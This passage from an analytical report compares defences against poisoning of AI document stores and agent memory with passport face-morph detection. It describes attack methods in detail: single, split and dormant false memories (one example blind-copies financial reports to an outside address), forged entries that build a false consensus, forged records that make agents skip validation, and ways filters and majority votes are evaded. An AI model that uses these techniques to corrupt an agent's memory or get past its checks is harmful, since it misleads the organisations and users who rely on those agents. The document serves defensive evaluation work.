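| PIGuard | 38% | 0.3% | 52% | 18% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48% | 5.3% | 48% | 47% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 53.3% | 29% | 11% |

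PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model as its guard, had the best overall result but still missed more than half of the attacks that look like ordinary information.

Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining did not meaningfully improve detection. That is fair for PromptArmor, which caught fewer attacks and raised more false alarms after retraining. It is too harsh on CommandSans, which caught more attacks while its false-alarm rate fell from 45% to 8.7%. PIGuard is harder to judge because it caught far more of the attacks that lack a visible signal but also raised many more false alarms, so some of the gain may come from flagging more inputs overall. Comparing PIGuard before and after retraining at the same false-alarm rate would settle this.

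No version caught even half of the attacks that had no visible signal. MINJA, an attack that slips false records into an agent's memory through ordinary questions, shows why such attacks are hard to detect. Sunil and colleagues report that moderation filters and memory sanitisation had already failed against it because its notes contained plausible reasoning and looked harmless in context. An instruction to look for a patient's data under a new number, for example, may be legitimate.

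### Harm that appears only later

A filter can also check a memory at the moment the agent tries to save it. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested such checks along with other defences on ten language models. (The paper shares its name with the attack by Wang and colleagues but is separate work.) Their benchmark, MemPoison-Bench, has 1,227 cases at three levels of difficulty:

- A single false record, such as a note that a company's software service has moved to an address the attacker controls.
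- A claim split across several records. One says that there are two deployment environments, another that the new one is faster, and a third gives its address.
- A dormant record that matters only in a certain situation, such as an instruction to send a blind copy of the month-end financial report to an outside address.

The table shows how often the agent later behaved as the attacker wanted, and how often it completed its task correctly when there was no attack.

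| Defence | All attacks | Single record | Split | Dormant | Correct without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 45% | 52% | 77% | 94% |
| Consistency check before saving | 20% | 5% | 23% | 28% | 94% |
| Language-model judge before saving | 18% | 12% | 22% | 19% | 94% |
| Memory sanitisation | 27% | 8% | 30% | 37% | 93% |
| Standard perplexity filter | 59% | 50% | 45% | 69% | 61% |
| Several defences combined | 11% | 4% | 12% | 14% | 94% |

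The consistency check stopped most attacks that used a single record but was less effective against the other two kinds. When records are checked one at a time, a statement that the company has two environments may not look wrong. But splitting a claim across records makes the attack harder, because the agent has to retrieve all the pieces together. When records were checked as they were saved, 39% of the split attacks got into memory, but the agent never retrieved the full set.

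Dormant records are a less convincing example of undetectable text, because an instruction to copy financial reports to a stranger looks suspicious as soon as someone writes it. A stronger guard might well catch it.

The last column is also less reassuring than it looks, because it doesn't count genuine memories that a defence refuses to store or withholds. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured these losses by running four defences on five long, harmless conversations. One defence, a filter that reorders and drops memories when the agent retrieves them, withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. In a blind check of 50 dropped memories, only two contained anything that justified dropping them. Yet the test detected no loss of accuracy in the agent's answers when the filter was used. An accuracy score can therefore miss many false alarms, at least when the test questions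 don't depend on the missing memories.

### Many attacks against many defences

Most of these results come from papers that introduce a new filter, attack or benchmark. The widest comparison for document stores, *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), tested 13 attacks against seven defences. It found that detection-based defences had a "negligible impact" on most types of attack. Hybrid defences, which combine detection with changes to the prompt or the system, did best but offered only partial protection.

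This benchmark is not fully independent. Several of its authors also wrote CorruptRAG, and two versions of CorruptRAG are among the 13 attacks. According to Kumar and Sahaym's survey, the benchmark's poisoned passages contain the exact target question. This should make detection easier, so an unusually difficult test is unlikely to explain the weak results. The results also show that including the exact question helps only the filters that can use it as a cue.

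*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), the newest large comparison for agent memory, varies the memory system instead of the filter. It tested poisoning attacks on agents with five memory systems, over task sequences of up to 60 sessions. All five systems were vulnerable, to different degrees. Attack success rose by about 2% to 31% when another language model revised the attack text for each system, using feedback from practice runs. A filter's results with one memory system may therefore be a poor guide to how well it protects another.

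### When there is no artefact to find

Filters that learn to recognize how an attack was made fail in much the same way as morph detectors. RAGuard did well on passages with copied questions, much as the University of Bologna's detector did well on morphs made with the university's own method. In both cases, the test attacks carried a mark that an attacker could avoid by using another method. Retraining on new attacks can help, as it did for CommandSans, but the next attack may not carry the same marks.

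The comparison with morphs is weaker for a plain false statement. A morph is always made by blending, even if the traces are faint, but someone who writes a wrong account number in a company memo uses the same words and software as an honest colleague. The false memo is closer to an older passport fraud, in which an accomplice submits an unedited photo of a look-alike.

A content filter can do little to detect memos in which only the account number is false. Suppose we copy a large set of genuine memos and change only the account number in each copy. If the filter cannot check which numbers are correct, and the false ones look just as ordinary, its scores will have the same distribution for both sets. It will therefore flag the same share of false memos as genuine ones at any threshold. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it misses 99% of the false memos.

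The argument applies to private or recent facts, which are often why a company sets up a document store. It doesn't hold as well for public facts, because the right answer may already be in the training data of a language-model guard. Leong's compliance memo was also suspicious in itself, since few companies send all their email to an outside address.

Genuine corrections make poisoned text even harder to filter out, because the two can be worded alike. CorruptRAG presents the right answer as outdated, just as an honest notice that a supplier has changed banks presents the old account number as outdated. A filter trained to reject such wording would also block the updates a company most needs. Kumar and Sahaym did not test whether filters can tell poisoned text from legitimate corrections.

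### What a better test would need

NIST has developers submit their morph detection software for testing on hidden data, but none of the text evaluations described here does this. The following design is an inference from NIST's method and the failures above, and it includes several of Kumar and Sahaym's reporting recommendations.

The tester would keep the poisoned texts private and run every filter on its own computers. Several groups should write the attacks, including people working without templates, so that the attacks don't all share the traces of a single program. The tester would also have to add new attacks regularly, because developers learn something from every score.

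Secrecy alone wouldn't remove shortcuts, so poisoned and genuine texts should have similar lengths, styles and overlap with the questions. The tester could check this by running filters that use only one feature, such as word count or a copied question. If one of these filters does well, the test set needs more work.

The genuine texts should include difficult cases, such as honest corrections, several sources that agree, and real policies that tell staff what to do. There must also be many of them, because a filter that raises no false alarms on 300 genuine documents could still have a true false alarm rate as high as about 1%, by a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of documents). Showing that the rate is below 0.3%, the rate that NIST's morph leaderboard uses, would take about 1,000 documents with no false alarms.

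Developers should fix their filters' thresholds before the test. The tester would then publish each filter's miss rate and false-alarm rate at its fixed threshold, and compare all filters at the same false-alarm rate. The tester should report results separately for one poisoned passage and for several, and for single, split and dormant memories, because an average can hide a complete failure in one of these cases.

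An attack should count only if it still works after any editing. The system has to retrieve the text, the false claim has to be intact, and the model has to accept it. Counting every answer that contains the claim can overstate how often the model accepts it. Dahal and Xiong first counted this way, and on one set of 100 questions they found 60 such answers both with and without TrustRAG, so the defense appeared useless. When a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the claim, the count was 35 without TrustRAG and 11 with it. Many of the answers produced with TrustRAG had mentioned the claim only to question or reject it. The judge also left some answers undecided, so people would need to check a sample.

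The attacks in a hidden test are not adapted to any particular filter, whereas real attackers can try different wordings until one gets through. A second round of testing should let an attacker do this with a limited number of attempts, as Jiao and colleagues did for GuardRAG.

Finally, the test should include pairs of documents that differ only in a private fact, like the memos with different account numbers. A filter given only the text should do no better than chance on these pairs. If it does better, the test set probably contains a clue that the testers overlooked.

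## How much does comparison with independent evidence help?

Differential detection compares a suspect photo with one that the applicant could not have edited, such as a live picture from a border gate. The differential detector in Mei Ngan's May 2026 example catches roughly 72% of morphs at a 1% false-alarm rate, according to Biometric Update.

Single-image detectors can beat that figure, but only on familiar morphing software. Ngan and Grother report more consistent results for differential detectors, including on morphing methods that NIST keeps secret from developers.

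### Why a second photo helps

Ngan and Grother's explanation is that differential detectors usually build on face recognition and compare identities, instead of looking for flaws in one image. An attacker can retouch a flaw such as a stray hairline without weakening the fraud, but has to leave the second identity in the photo because the traveller needs it to get through the gate.

The same conclusion follows from the geometry of embeddings. If the embeddings of two people's faces are an angle θ apart, a morph's angles to them add up to at least θ. For two strangers at 90°, a morph halfway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each. If the attacker moves it to within 30° of the accomplice, that similarity rises to 0.87, but its similarity to the traveller drops to 0.50. Both angles can be small only if the two people look very alike.

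Detection is harder because two genuine photos of one person don't always score close to 1. A face changes over the life of a passport, and Ngan and Grother warn that photos taken a decade or more apart can score low enough to look suspicious. Injury, plastic surgery and poor image quality have the same effect.

Results also depend on whether the trusted photo shows the accomplice or the criminal. *Face Re-morphing* (2026) describes a detector that blends the suspect photo with the trusted one and measures how their similarity changes. On one test set, the similarity score alone had an equal error rate of 15% for accomplices and 1.7% for criminals. The best re-morphing result shown for that set lowered these rates to 11% and 1.1%. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a detector will do better at the border, where the criminal shows up, than at a passport office that has only the accomplice to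 compare with, but by then the office will already have issued the passport.

A gate camera could also record a short video. Comparing the passport photo with many frames should reduce errors from blur, a blink or an awkward angle, which vary from frame to frame. It would do little to reduce errors from ageing, which affects every frame in the same way.

### Recovering the hidden face

A detector's alarm doesn't identify the second person in a morph. Demorphing tries to reconstruct that person's face. If an office has a trusted photo of the accomplice, and the two faces line up, software can in principle reverse the formula for mixing pixels:

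traveller = (blend − (1 − α) × accomplice) / α

If both people contributed equally to the blend, subtracting the accomplice's face from twice the blend gives the traveller's hidden face. The same subtraction on a genuine photo gives the applicant's own face. An office can therefore check whether the result matches the applicant. If it doesn't, investigators have a picture of someone to look for. But the subtraction also doubles any error in the blend, such as a misplaced landmark, and more than triples it if the traveller contributed only 30%.

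Without a trusted photo, the software must recover two unknown faces from one picture. *Facial Demorphing from a Single Morph Using a Latent Conditional GAN* (2025) reports that existing methods often return two faces that look like the morph. A network can easily learn this mistake because averaging two copies of a morph gives the same morph. Other methods assume that new morphs were made with the same software as those in their training data, a weakness they share with single-image detectors.

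The GAN method separates the faces in a compressed representation rather than in the pixels. Its developers trained it on morphs of synthetic faces and tested it on real faces blended with other techniques, and it outperformed earlier methods. Even so, a face reconstructed from the suspect photo alone is a lead for investigators, not independent evidence. NIST now has a separate test for demorphing.

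### Searching the photos an office already has

Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4A*, tested whether the one-to-many searches that many passport offices already run can reveal morphs. They searched a gallery of 1.6 million people with eight face recognition algorithms and kept only the two highest scores from each search.

When someone renews a passport with a genuine photo, a search of the gallery should return their old photo first with a very high score and a stranger second with a low one. A morph lowers the first score because only half of the face belongs to the applicant. If the traveller is also in the gallery, the second score rises. The researchers trained a small neural network to recognise these patterns. The table gives the share of morphs that the best algorithm caught in each case.

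| Earlier photos in the gallery | Caught at 0.1% false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One of the applicant and one of the traveller | 74% | 92% |
| One of the applicant, none of the traveller | 65% | 77% |
| Two or more of the applicant, with or without the traveller | 83% | about 98% |
| None of either person | 0.2% | – |

The first two rows come from different algorithms, and no office could get both results from one system. At the 0.1% setting, NEC's algorithm caught 74% of morphs when both people were enrolled but only 29% when the traveller was not enrolled. Idemia's caught 38.5% when both were enrolled and 65% when the traveller was not. An office doesn't know in advance whether the hidden traveller is in its files, so it should look at both figures for the software it has.

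Extra photos of the applicant helped a great deal. With only the applicant enrolled, SenseTime's algorithm caught 25% of morphs when it had one earlier photo for comparison and 83% when it had two or more, though the second test used a smaller set of morphs. A genuine applicant with two old photos on file should get two very high scores, so the network has two chances to detect a score that is too low.

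For first-time applicants, the search is almost useless. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the best algorithm caught 0.2% of morphs, while flagging photos at random would catch 0.1%. Ngan and Grother describe an exception that the 2022 experiment didn't test. If the traveller already has a record, the search should return the traveller's photo with a fairly high score, even though the applicant claims to be new.

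All the morphs in the experiment were equal blends from one University of Bologna tool, and the network was trained on morphs of the same kind. The method relies on identity rather than traces of editing, so it may well work on morphs from other tools, but Ngan and colleagues left testing that for later work. A morph weighted towards the applicant would probably be harder to catch, since it would lower the first score less. However, the researchers kept only the 52% of their morphs that fooled every matcher they tried, so failed blends did not make the task easier.

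The old photos also have to be genuine. If an office accepted a morph ten years ago and the same two people now submit a similar one, the new morph will match the old one very well. The search would then treat the earlier fraud as evidence that the new photo is genuine.

### Comparing documents with each other

A document store rarely has anything like a live picture to check its documents against. Most defences compare the retrieved documents with one another and assume that the majority are right.

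Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, designed RobustRAG to stop one poisoned passage from influencing how the model reads the others. It works in three steps:

1. The system divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, which may hold just one passage each.
2. The model answers the question once for each group, without seeing the rest.
3. The system combines the answers in a way that limits how much any one of them can count.

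For multiple-choice questions, the third step can be a vote. Suppose a system retrieves ten passages and the attacker can add one, displacing the lowest-ranked genuine passage. If six of the other nine lead to answer A, two lead to B and one gives no answer, A leads by four votes. The poisoned passage can add only one vote to B, so A wins whatever the attacker writes.

Free-text answers are harder to count because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are different strings. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords, counts each one at most once per answer, and prompts the model to write a final answer from the frequent ones. A second version combines the model's probabilities for each next word.

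On one set of questions about recent events, with no attack, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly and an ordinary system answered 69%. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could also prove that RobustRAG's answer would stay correct whatever a bounded number of poisoned passages contained. The ordinary system had no such guarantee. The proof requires useful unpoisoned passages to outnumber poisoned ones. Xiang and colleagues point out that when they don't, even a person who had only those passages couldn't answer accurately.

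*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that removes suspicious documents before the model sees them. A second, smaller model reads the question alone and then with each document. The difference between its internal states in the two readings is a list of numbers that represents the document's effect. The filter subtracts the average effect, which mostly reflects the documents' shared topic, and finds a central point that a minority of outliers can't move far. It discards documents far from that point and keeps at most half of the retrieved set.

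Quan and colleagues compared it with other defences, using ten retrieved documents, one of them poisoned. These are the results for PoisonedRAG attacks on the model Llama 3.1 8B. "Correct" is the share of questions answered correctly without an attack, and "fooled" is the share for which an attack produced the false answer.

| Defence | Natural Questions: correct | fooled | HotpotQA: correct | fooled | MS MARCO: correct | fooled |
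|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 38% | 76% | 51% | 86% | 32% |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 6% | 55% | 23% | 79% | 6% |
| TrustRAG | 81% | 9% | 71% | 19% | 89% | 8% |
| RAGSentinel | 71% | 3% | 61% | 6% | 72% | 5% |

RAGSentinel stopped the most attacks, but it also lowered accuracy by between 7 and 15 percentage points when nobody was attacking. Quan and colleagues call its accuracy competitive, a description that better fits the results for the other two models they tested. RobustRAG lost the most accuracy on HotpotQA, probably because those questions require facts from more than one document and RobustRAG can't combine facts across its groups. TrustRAG also draws on what the model learned in training, which helps with public facts but not with a supplier's bank account.

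Quan and colleagues prove that RAGSentinel removes every poisoned document if these make up less than half of the retrieved set and their effects are far enough from those of the genuine ones. They acknowledge that the second condition won't hold for every false document, and the first becomes harder to meet as an attacker adds documents. In tests with the model Mistral 7B, the attack succeeded less than 14% of the time when up to two of ten documents were poisoned. With four or more, the model gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one.

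The majority of documents can also be out of date. If nine old documents give a supplier's previous account number and one genuine notice gives the new one, a defence that follows the majority may remove the notice, which is the only correct document. None of these experiments measures how often that happens.

### Comparing the conclusions that memories lead to

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dormant record that tells an agent to prioritise urgent-looking emails. This advice is usually reasonable but harmful when the email is a phishing message.

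A-MemGuard therefore compares what the memories would lead the agent to do. For each retrieved memory, the model generates an explanation of how that memory applies to the current request, and the system reduces the explanation to a chain of entities and relations. The system leaves out any memory whose chain differs too much from the rest. It also stores the rejected chain as a "lesson" and makes the agent revise any later plan that resembles it.

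Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut attack success by more than 95% on several benchmarks, and by over 60% for attacks in which the agent had stored its own mistakes as examples. They assume that most of the agent's memories are genuine, but an attacker who can write repeatedly may break that assumption. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that defeated A-MemGuard with forged entries that supported one another until they became the consensus.

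When an agent has only one memory, there is nothing to compare it with. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that includes an adapted version of A-MemGuard, skips the consensus check in that case and does not count the record as safe. The agent is then in much the same position as a passport office with a first-time applicant.

One alternative is to ask for more evidence. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), A-MemGuard's consistency checker compares each new claim with the claim's cited sources and the five most similar beliefs already in memory. A claim that passes every check enters the shared memory. If the checker has nothing to compare a claim with, it requests evidence.

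### Five random draws from twenty memories

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) calculates how much protection repeated sampling can give. After rejecting entries without a valid signature, the system retrieves the 20 most relevant memories. It draws five of them at random, answers the question from those five, and repeats the process from the full 20 until it has five answers. A judge model labels the answers, and the system chooses the most common label.

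Suppose one of the 20 memories is poisoned. Each draw leaves out 15 memories, so the chance of a clean draw is 15/20, or 0.75. In the worst case, every draw that includes the poisoned memory produces the attacker's answer. The attacker then wins if this happens in at least three of the five draws:

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 0.104

The bound is therefore 10.4%. With two poisoned memories, the chance of a clean draw falls to (15/20) × (14/19), or 0.55, and the bound rises to 40.2%. With three, the bound is 68.4%.

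Sharma tested the method on 15 questions about the policies of an invented company. With one poisoned memory and 20 genuine ones in the store, the attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials. In a smaller store, with only 11 memories to draw from, it succeeded 37.8% of the time, against an upper bound of 41.5%. The measured rates are close to the worst case because the model usually relied on the poisoned memory when it appeared in a draw.

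The method needs ten model calls per question instead of one, and the full defence lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%.

In theory, separate groups, as in RobustRAG, should work better. Suppose the system shuffles the 20 memories into five groups of four, gets one answer from each group and requires three matching votes. One poisoned memory can corrupt only one group, and two poisoned memories can corrupt at most two groups.

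| Poisoned memories among 20 | Worst case, five random draws | Worst case, five separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 0% |
| 2 | 40.2% | 0% |
| 3 | 68.4% | 56.1% |

Random draws do worse because the same poisoned memory can turn up in several of them. Sharma is right that a persistent attacker can plant an entry in every group, but such an attacker also defeats random draws. Both methods can miss a fact that appears in only one genuine memory, since most draws or groups won't contain it.

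### How a consistent lie wins a vote

Suppose three of five answers come from clean draws and two from poisoned ones. The clean answers might be "I don't know", "The policy doesn't specify a limit" and "I can't find that figure". Both poisoned answers are "The limit is $50,000". If the system counts identical strings, the false answer wins with two votes because the clean answers are worded differently and get one each.

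Sharma calls this the consistent minority effect. In a single run of the 15 questions, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when the system counted strings and 13.3% when it counted the judge's labels. The 13.3% was partly luck, since the rate over 450 trials was 37.8%, but the improvement is still large.

The proof assumes that the attacker needs three votes, but the judge has three labels (correct, malicious and neither), so a vote can tie with two malicious, two correct and one neither. If the attacker won every time at least two draws were poisoned, the bound for one poisoned memory would rise from 10.4% to 36.7%. Giving an answer only if it gets three votes would close this gap in the proof.

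The labels are also impractical, because a judge would need the real policy to label an answer about a private company policy malicious, and a system that had the policy wouldn't need a vote. A working version would have to group answers by meaning without access to the correct answer.

Sharma also tested a simplified stand-in for A-MemGuard, and the stand-in let through 3.8% of the attacks. It compares the answer based on memory with one based only on the model's general knowledge, and uses the second if they disagree. This blocks a false company policy, but it would probably block a true one too, because the model has no general knowledge of either.

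### Several documents, one author

The number of documents that agree matters less than whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose five sources are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only 5.8% of the time. If four of them copied the fifth, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single source.

A live face at a border gate is independent of the passport photo in this sense. The accomplice chose the photo, perhaps years earlier, but can't choose what the camera captures at the gate. The traveller could still try to fool the camera, but that would be a separate attack.

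Web pages lack this separation. One person can publish the same false claim on five sites, and honest sites may copy it. Agent memories can share a source too. If an agent saves an email, a summary of it and a procedure based on the summary, all three entries look like separate support for the email's claim.

A defence could try to count origins instead of documents, so that ten pages from one company count once. This needs reliable information about who wrote what, and an attacker may use several names. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das consider an attacker who controls a few user accounts. They argue that defences that read only the content of entries miss the signs that coordinated attacks leave in metadata, the information stored about those entries. A careful attacker could presumably hide some of those signs by spreading out their entries, much as a morpher retouches a photo.

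### Claims an agent can check for itself

An agent can check some claims in its memory against evidence as direct as a live photo. It can look up the price of a part in the seller's catalogue, open a file to see whether it exists, or rerun a program's tests to see whether they pass. An attacker who can write to the agent's memory usually can't also change the results of these checks.

*MemGuard* (2026), which is separate from A-MemGuard, stores the outcome of such checks with each memory. After a task, a verifier assesses what the agent did. If the verifier is too uncertain, it re-examines the evidence and risks. The system then marks each new memory as active, provisional or rejected.

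A stored result can be outdated or forged. Karamchandani and colleagues forged entries to show that earlier software had already validated some data, so the agent skipped its own validation. Agents store results to avoid repeating work, so rechecking everything would defeat the purpose. But a quick test is worth rerunning when skipping it could mean importing false patient records.

The check also has to use sources that the attacker doesn't control. Looking up a price on the page the memory came from shows only that the page hasn't changed. Tests that the attacker wrote will pass on the attacker's code. Calling a supplier to confirm a new bank account works if the phone number comes from an old contract, but not if it comes from the email announcing the change.

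Other claims cannot be checked by measurement, such as a stored memory that a user prefers short answers, that a manager approved an exception last spring, or that a customer agreed to a discount on the phone. The agent can ask the person involved, if they are available and remember. Otherwise it can only consider who created the record and whether anyone could have changed it since.

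## What do trusted capture and signed records guarantee?

When nobody can check a claim directly, the next best evidence is where the record came from. Passport agencies use digital signatures to establish this, and some designers of agent memory now do the same. A valid signature shows that a record came from a known source and hasn't been altered since it was signed, but not that the record is true. If an agency signs a photo that morphs two people's faces, the signature is still valid.

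### What a passport's signature covers

Passport chips follow Doc 9303, a specification from ICAO, the UN aviation body. The chip stores data in numbered groups, with the printed personal details in the first and the face image in the second. The issuing agency computes a hash of each group, a short string that changes if anyone alters the data, and signs the list of hashes with a private key. A border system recomputes the hashes, compares them with the signed list and checks the signature with the agency's public key. A certificate ties that key to the issuing country.

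If a thief replaces the photo on a stolen chip, the new image has a different hash and the check fails. The thief can't sign a new list of hashes without the agency's key. But if an applicant submits a morph, the agency hashes and signs it like any other photo, and every later check correctly shows that the data is unchanged and came from the agency.

The signature therefore identifies the agency, not whoever made the picture. The same signature covers any fingerprints on the chip. Ngan and Grother point out that officials often collect these in person, which gives applicants much less opportunity to manipulate them. In the Slovenian cases, the chips held the owner's real fingerprints next to a morphed face. A border guard can't tell from the signature that the fingerprints came from a scanner in the office and the face image came from the applicant.

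### Who takes the photo

To trust a photo, an agency has to control how it is taken. Ngan and Grother put most trust in attended live capture, where a trusted member of staff is present as the applicant is photographed in person. This stops morphs, and also the older fraud in which an accomplice submits an unedited photo of a look-alike. The drawback they mention is that the nearest office may be far away. Even a live photo can't confirm the applicant's name, so someone with a stolen birth certificate could still get a passport with a genuine photo and a false name.

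Certified photographers can shorten the applicant's trip. Ngan and Grother list those working in places such as town halls and post offices under attended capture, but they also list certified photographers among the less trusted alternatives. They recommend training and vetting the photographers and sending the photos straight to the agency. Even so, the agency then depends on many more people, any of whom might take a bribe or accept a file that a customer brings.

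A secured photo booth takes the picture without a photographer and sends it directly to the agency's servers, with cryptographic protection so that nobody can tamper with it or upload a different one. But an applicant alone in the booth can hold up a tablet that displays a morph. The booth therefore needs presentation attack detection, software that checks for a screen, print or mask in place of a live face.

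A protected phone app has the same weakness. The applicant also controls the phone, so they may be able to feed the app a file as if it came from the camera, which is called an injection attack. Ngan and Grother don't rank booths against apps, but the risk of injection is a good reason to trust a booth more.

They also suggest that a border gate could skip morph detection for passports from countries known to use live, attended capture. That would reduce false alarms, but it would be a rough rule because a country's older passports may still contain photos that applicants supplied. A signed note of how the agency obtained each photo would be more precise.

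### What Germany changed in 2025

Germany moved part of the way towards trusted capture on 1 May 2025. Its Federal Ministry of the Interior says that offices no longer accept paper photos for passports and identity cards because of the risk of forged photos. Applicants can be photographed at the office, if it has the equipment, or go to a photographer. The photographer uploads the picture to a secure cloud and gives the applicant a printed code, which the office uses to download it. The municipality of Stockstadt told residents in *Gesetzesaenderung Lichtbild zum 1.5.2025* (2025) that selfies and pictures from phone apps or booths outside the offices were no longer allowed.

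Photographers' associations won the photographer option as a compromise, according to *Deployment of live enrollment of facial images in Germany* (2025), an interior ministry presentation at an ICAO symposium. Registered photographers log in with their electronic identity cards and upload encrypted photos. The login identifies the sender and the encryption protects the photo in transit, but neither shows that the photo contains only one person's face.

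In its draft of the detailed rules, the *Ordinance amending the Identity Card Ordinance, the Passport Ordinance, the Residence Ordinance* (2023), the Federal Ministry of the Interior and for Community considered security checks on photographers but rejected them because they would put a whole trade under "blanket suspicion". It chose instead to identify photographers reliably and bar anyone found to have sent manipulated pictures. This deters fraud more than it prevents it, since an office has to discover a morph before it can bar the sender. The draft also allowed photo devices connected directly to an authority's network, and paper photos in exceptional cases.

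In June 2026 the German federal government told Green members of parliament that about 40% of the photos that offices process come from photographers through the cloud (*Auswirkungen der verpflichtenden Nutzung von elektronischen Lichtbildern im Passwesen und dem PointID-System*, 2026). Germany issues around 14 million identity documents a year, so if that share holds for all of them, photographers supply more than five million photos a year.

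About 4,950 of some 6,500 offices have PointID, a photo terminal from the state-owned printer Bundesdruckerei. According to Bundesdruckerei's *PointID Produktblatt*, staff can supervise the picture or applicants can take it themselves. Self-service is closer to a photo booth than to attended capture, although a clerk can still compare the photo with the applicant.

Nobody can yet say whether the rules have reduced morphing. The government has no figures on morphs in German documents from before or after the change. Police record suspected cases under document forgery, a category too broad to show an effect. It had 87,652 cases in 2024 and 87,969 in 2025, when the rules applied for only eight months. Because German passports can last ten years, some with photos from the old system will remain valid until 2035. Fraunhofer IGD's *Digital Passport Photos Offer Better Protection* warns that digital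 photos alone don't remove the risk of morphing. The institute develops detection software and so has an interest in saying this, but the point is correct, because a morph can also be a digital file.

A photo at the office costs €6, while the members of parliament put the usual studio price at €10 to €30. Municipalities get the terminals free, but the fee for an identity card rose from €37 to €46 in February 2026. The German Chamber of Industry and Commerce called the increase an "impermissible cross-subsidization" of the terminals, according to heise online's *Despite criticism from business community*. In the government's breakdown, €7.46 of the fee pays for infrastructure, which includes equipment for capturing biometric data and much else, so the terminals' share is unknown.

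The 2023 draft estimated that authorities would spend an extra €29.5 million a year, but this includes the cost of other changes, such as delivering documents to people's homes. The interior ministry (Bundesministerium des Innern) has since reported more work per identity card application, and its *Verordnung zur Entlastung der Bundespolizei und der Verwaltung* lists digital photo transmission as one of several causes.

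### Signing an agent's memories

SMSR, the defence that answers a question several times from random samples of memories, also has a signing half. When the agent saves a memory, a signing service computes a keyed code:

code = HMAC_K(content ‖ session ID ‖ time)

HMAC is a standard function that computes a code from data and a secret key, K. The symbol ‖ means that the items are joined end to end. Someone who doesn't know K has practically no chance of producing the right code for a new or altered entry. At retrieval, the system recomputes each code and ignores any entry whose stored code doesn't match.

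Passports need a different kind of signature because the key that checks an HMAC code can also create one. With HMAC, every border post would need the key, and anyone who stole it from one post could forge passports. A company that writes and reads its own memory store can use HMAC, provided it keeps the key away from the database and the agent.

Sharma tested signing on the same 15 policy questions used to test sampling. An unsigned attacker writes directly to the database, for example through a misconfigured cloud service. An authorised attacker is an ordinary user whose conversations the agent saves. The table gives attack success rates, with ranges across different versions of each attack.

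| Attack | No defence | Content filters | Signing | Signing and sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned | 93–100% | 87–100% | 0% | 0% |
| Authorised, one false entry | 93–100% | not tested | 93–100% | 38–43% |
| Authorised, three false entries | 93–100% | not tested | 93–100% | 93–96% |

The zeros follow from the design, since the system never shows the model an entry without a valid code. They confirm that the software works, but they are little evidence of how often real attackers cannot get their entries signed. Signing did not protect against authorised attackers, because the service signs whatever the agent saves. In the lower two rows, only sampling gave any protection, and in these small stores that protection had nearly disappeared by the third false entry.

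Sharma also ran a full attack on a store with 20 genuine memories. The attacker only talked to the agent, and the agent wrote the false entry. That entry was among the retrieved memories in all 150 trials. The attack succeeded 65.3% of the time without a defence and 5.3% with both halves of SMSR. Since the agent had signed the false entry, the whole improvement must have come from sampling. In three of the 15 scenarios, the agent rejected the false claim as implausible even without a defence.

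Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 90% with signing alone and was 85% with signing and sampling together. Sharma ran 80 of these trials across four configurations. If each configuration had 20 trials, the difference between 90% and 85% is one answer, which is too small to measure how much sampling lowers accuracy.

Signing has a drawback that this test doesn't measure. Sharma recommends changing the key every 30 to 90 days, which invalidates every memory signed with the old one. An agent that loses its memories that often loses much of the benefit of having them. The operator could re-sign the old entries with the new key, but that would make any false entries valid again too.

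A valid code also doesn't show that an entry is current. Suppose a supplier changes banks and the company deletes the entry with the old account number. An attacker who has a recent backup and can add to the database could reinsert that entry with its code. Until the key changes, the check as Sharma describes it would accept the copy, because the content, session and time still match the code. His tests don't include this attack.

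### Can a filter give a guarantee without signatures?

Sharma argues that signing, or something like it, is necessary. His theorem covers any fixed filter that admits or rejects a memory based only on the memory's text and the user's question. He assumes that for any question, someone can write fluent text whose embedding is as close to the question's as they like. He concludes that no such filter can guarantee protection, because an attacker can always write a false memory that it admits.

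The theorem is wrong as stated. A filter that rejects everything meets its conditions and admits no false memories. Such a filter would make the memory useless, but the theorem doesn't require the filter to be useful. The proof shows that a false memory can be close to the question, then assumes without justification that the filter will admit it.

Requiring the filter to admit some ordinary text doesn't quite fix the problem. A filter that admits only sentences copied word for word from an approved company handbook admits plenty of ordinary text and, as long as the handbook is right, rejects every false memory. But when the handbook goes out of date, the filter also rejects any new text that would correct it.

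A filter that must admit honest updates it cannot check will also admit false updates that look the same. Suppose two companies have identical records. At the first, the expense limit really has risen to $50,000, and an employee writes a memo to say so. At the second, the limit hasn't changed, but an attacker writes the same memo word for word. The filter receives the same text and the same question in both cases, so if it admits the honest memo, it also admits the false one.

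A filter that makes random choices does no better, since it would admit both memos equally often.

A filter that uses only the text and the question can't accept all honest updates on matters it can't check and also guarantee to keep out false ones. Such a filter may still stop most real attacks, since many attackers write less convincing memos than this one. Sharma's content filters did badly against every version of the unsigned attack, but that is evidence only about those filters.

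The repaired argument also doesn't show that every kind of guarantee needs signatures. Sampling gives a guarantee without reading the text, by assuming a limit on the number of false entries, and Sharma accepts that the theorem doesn't apply to sampling.

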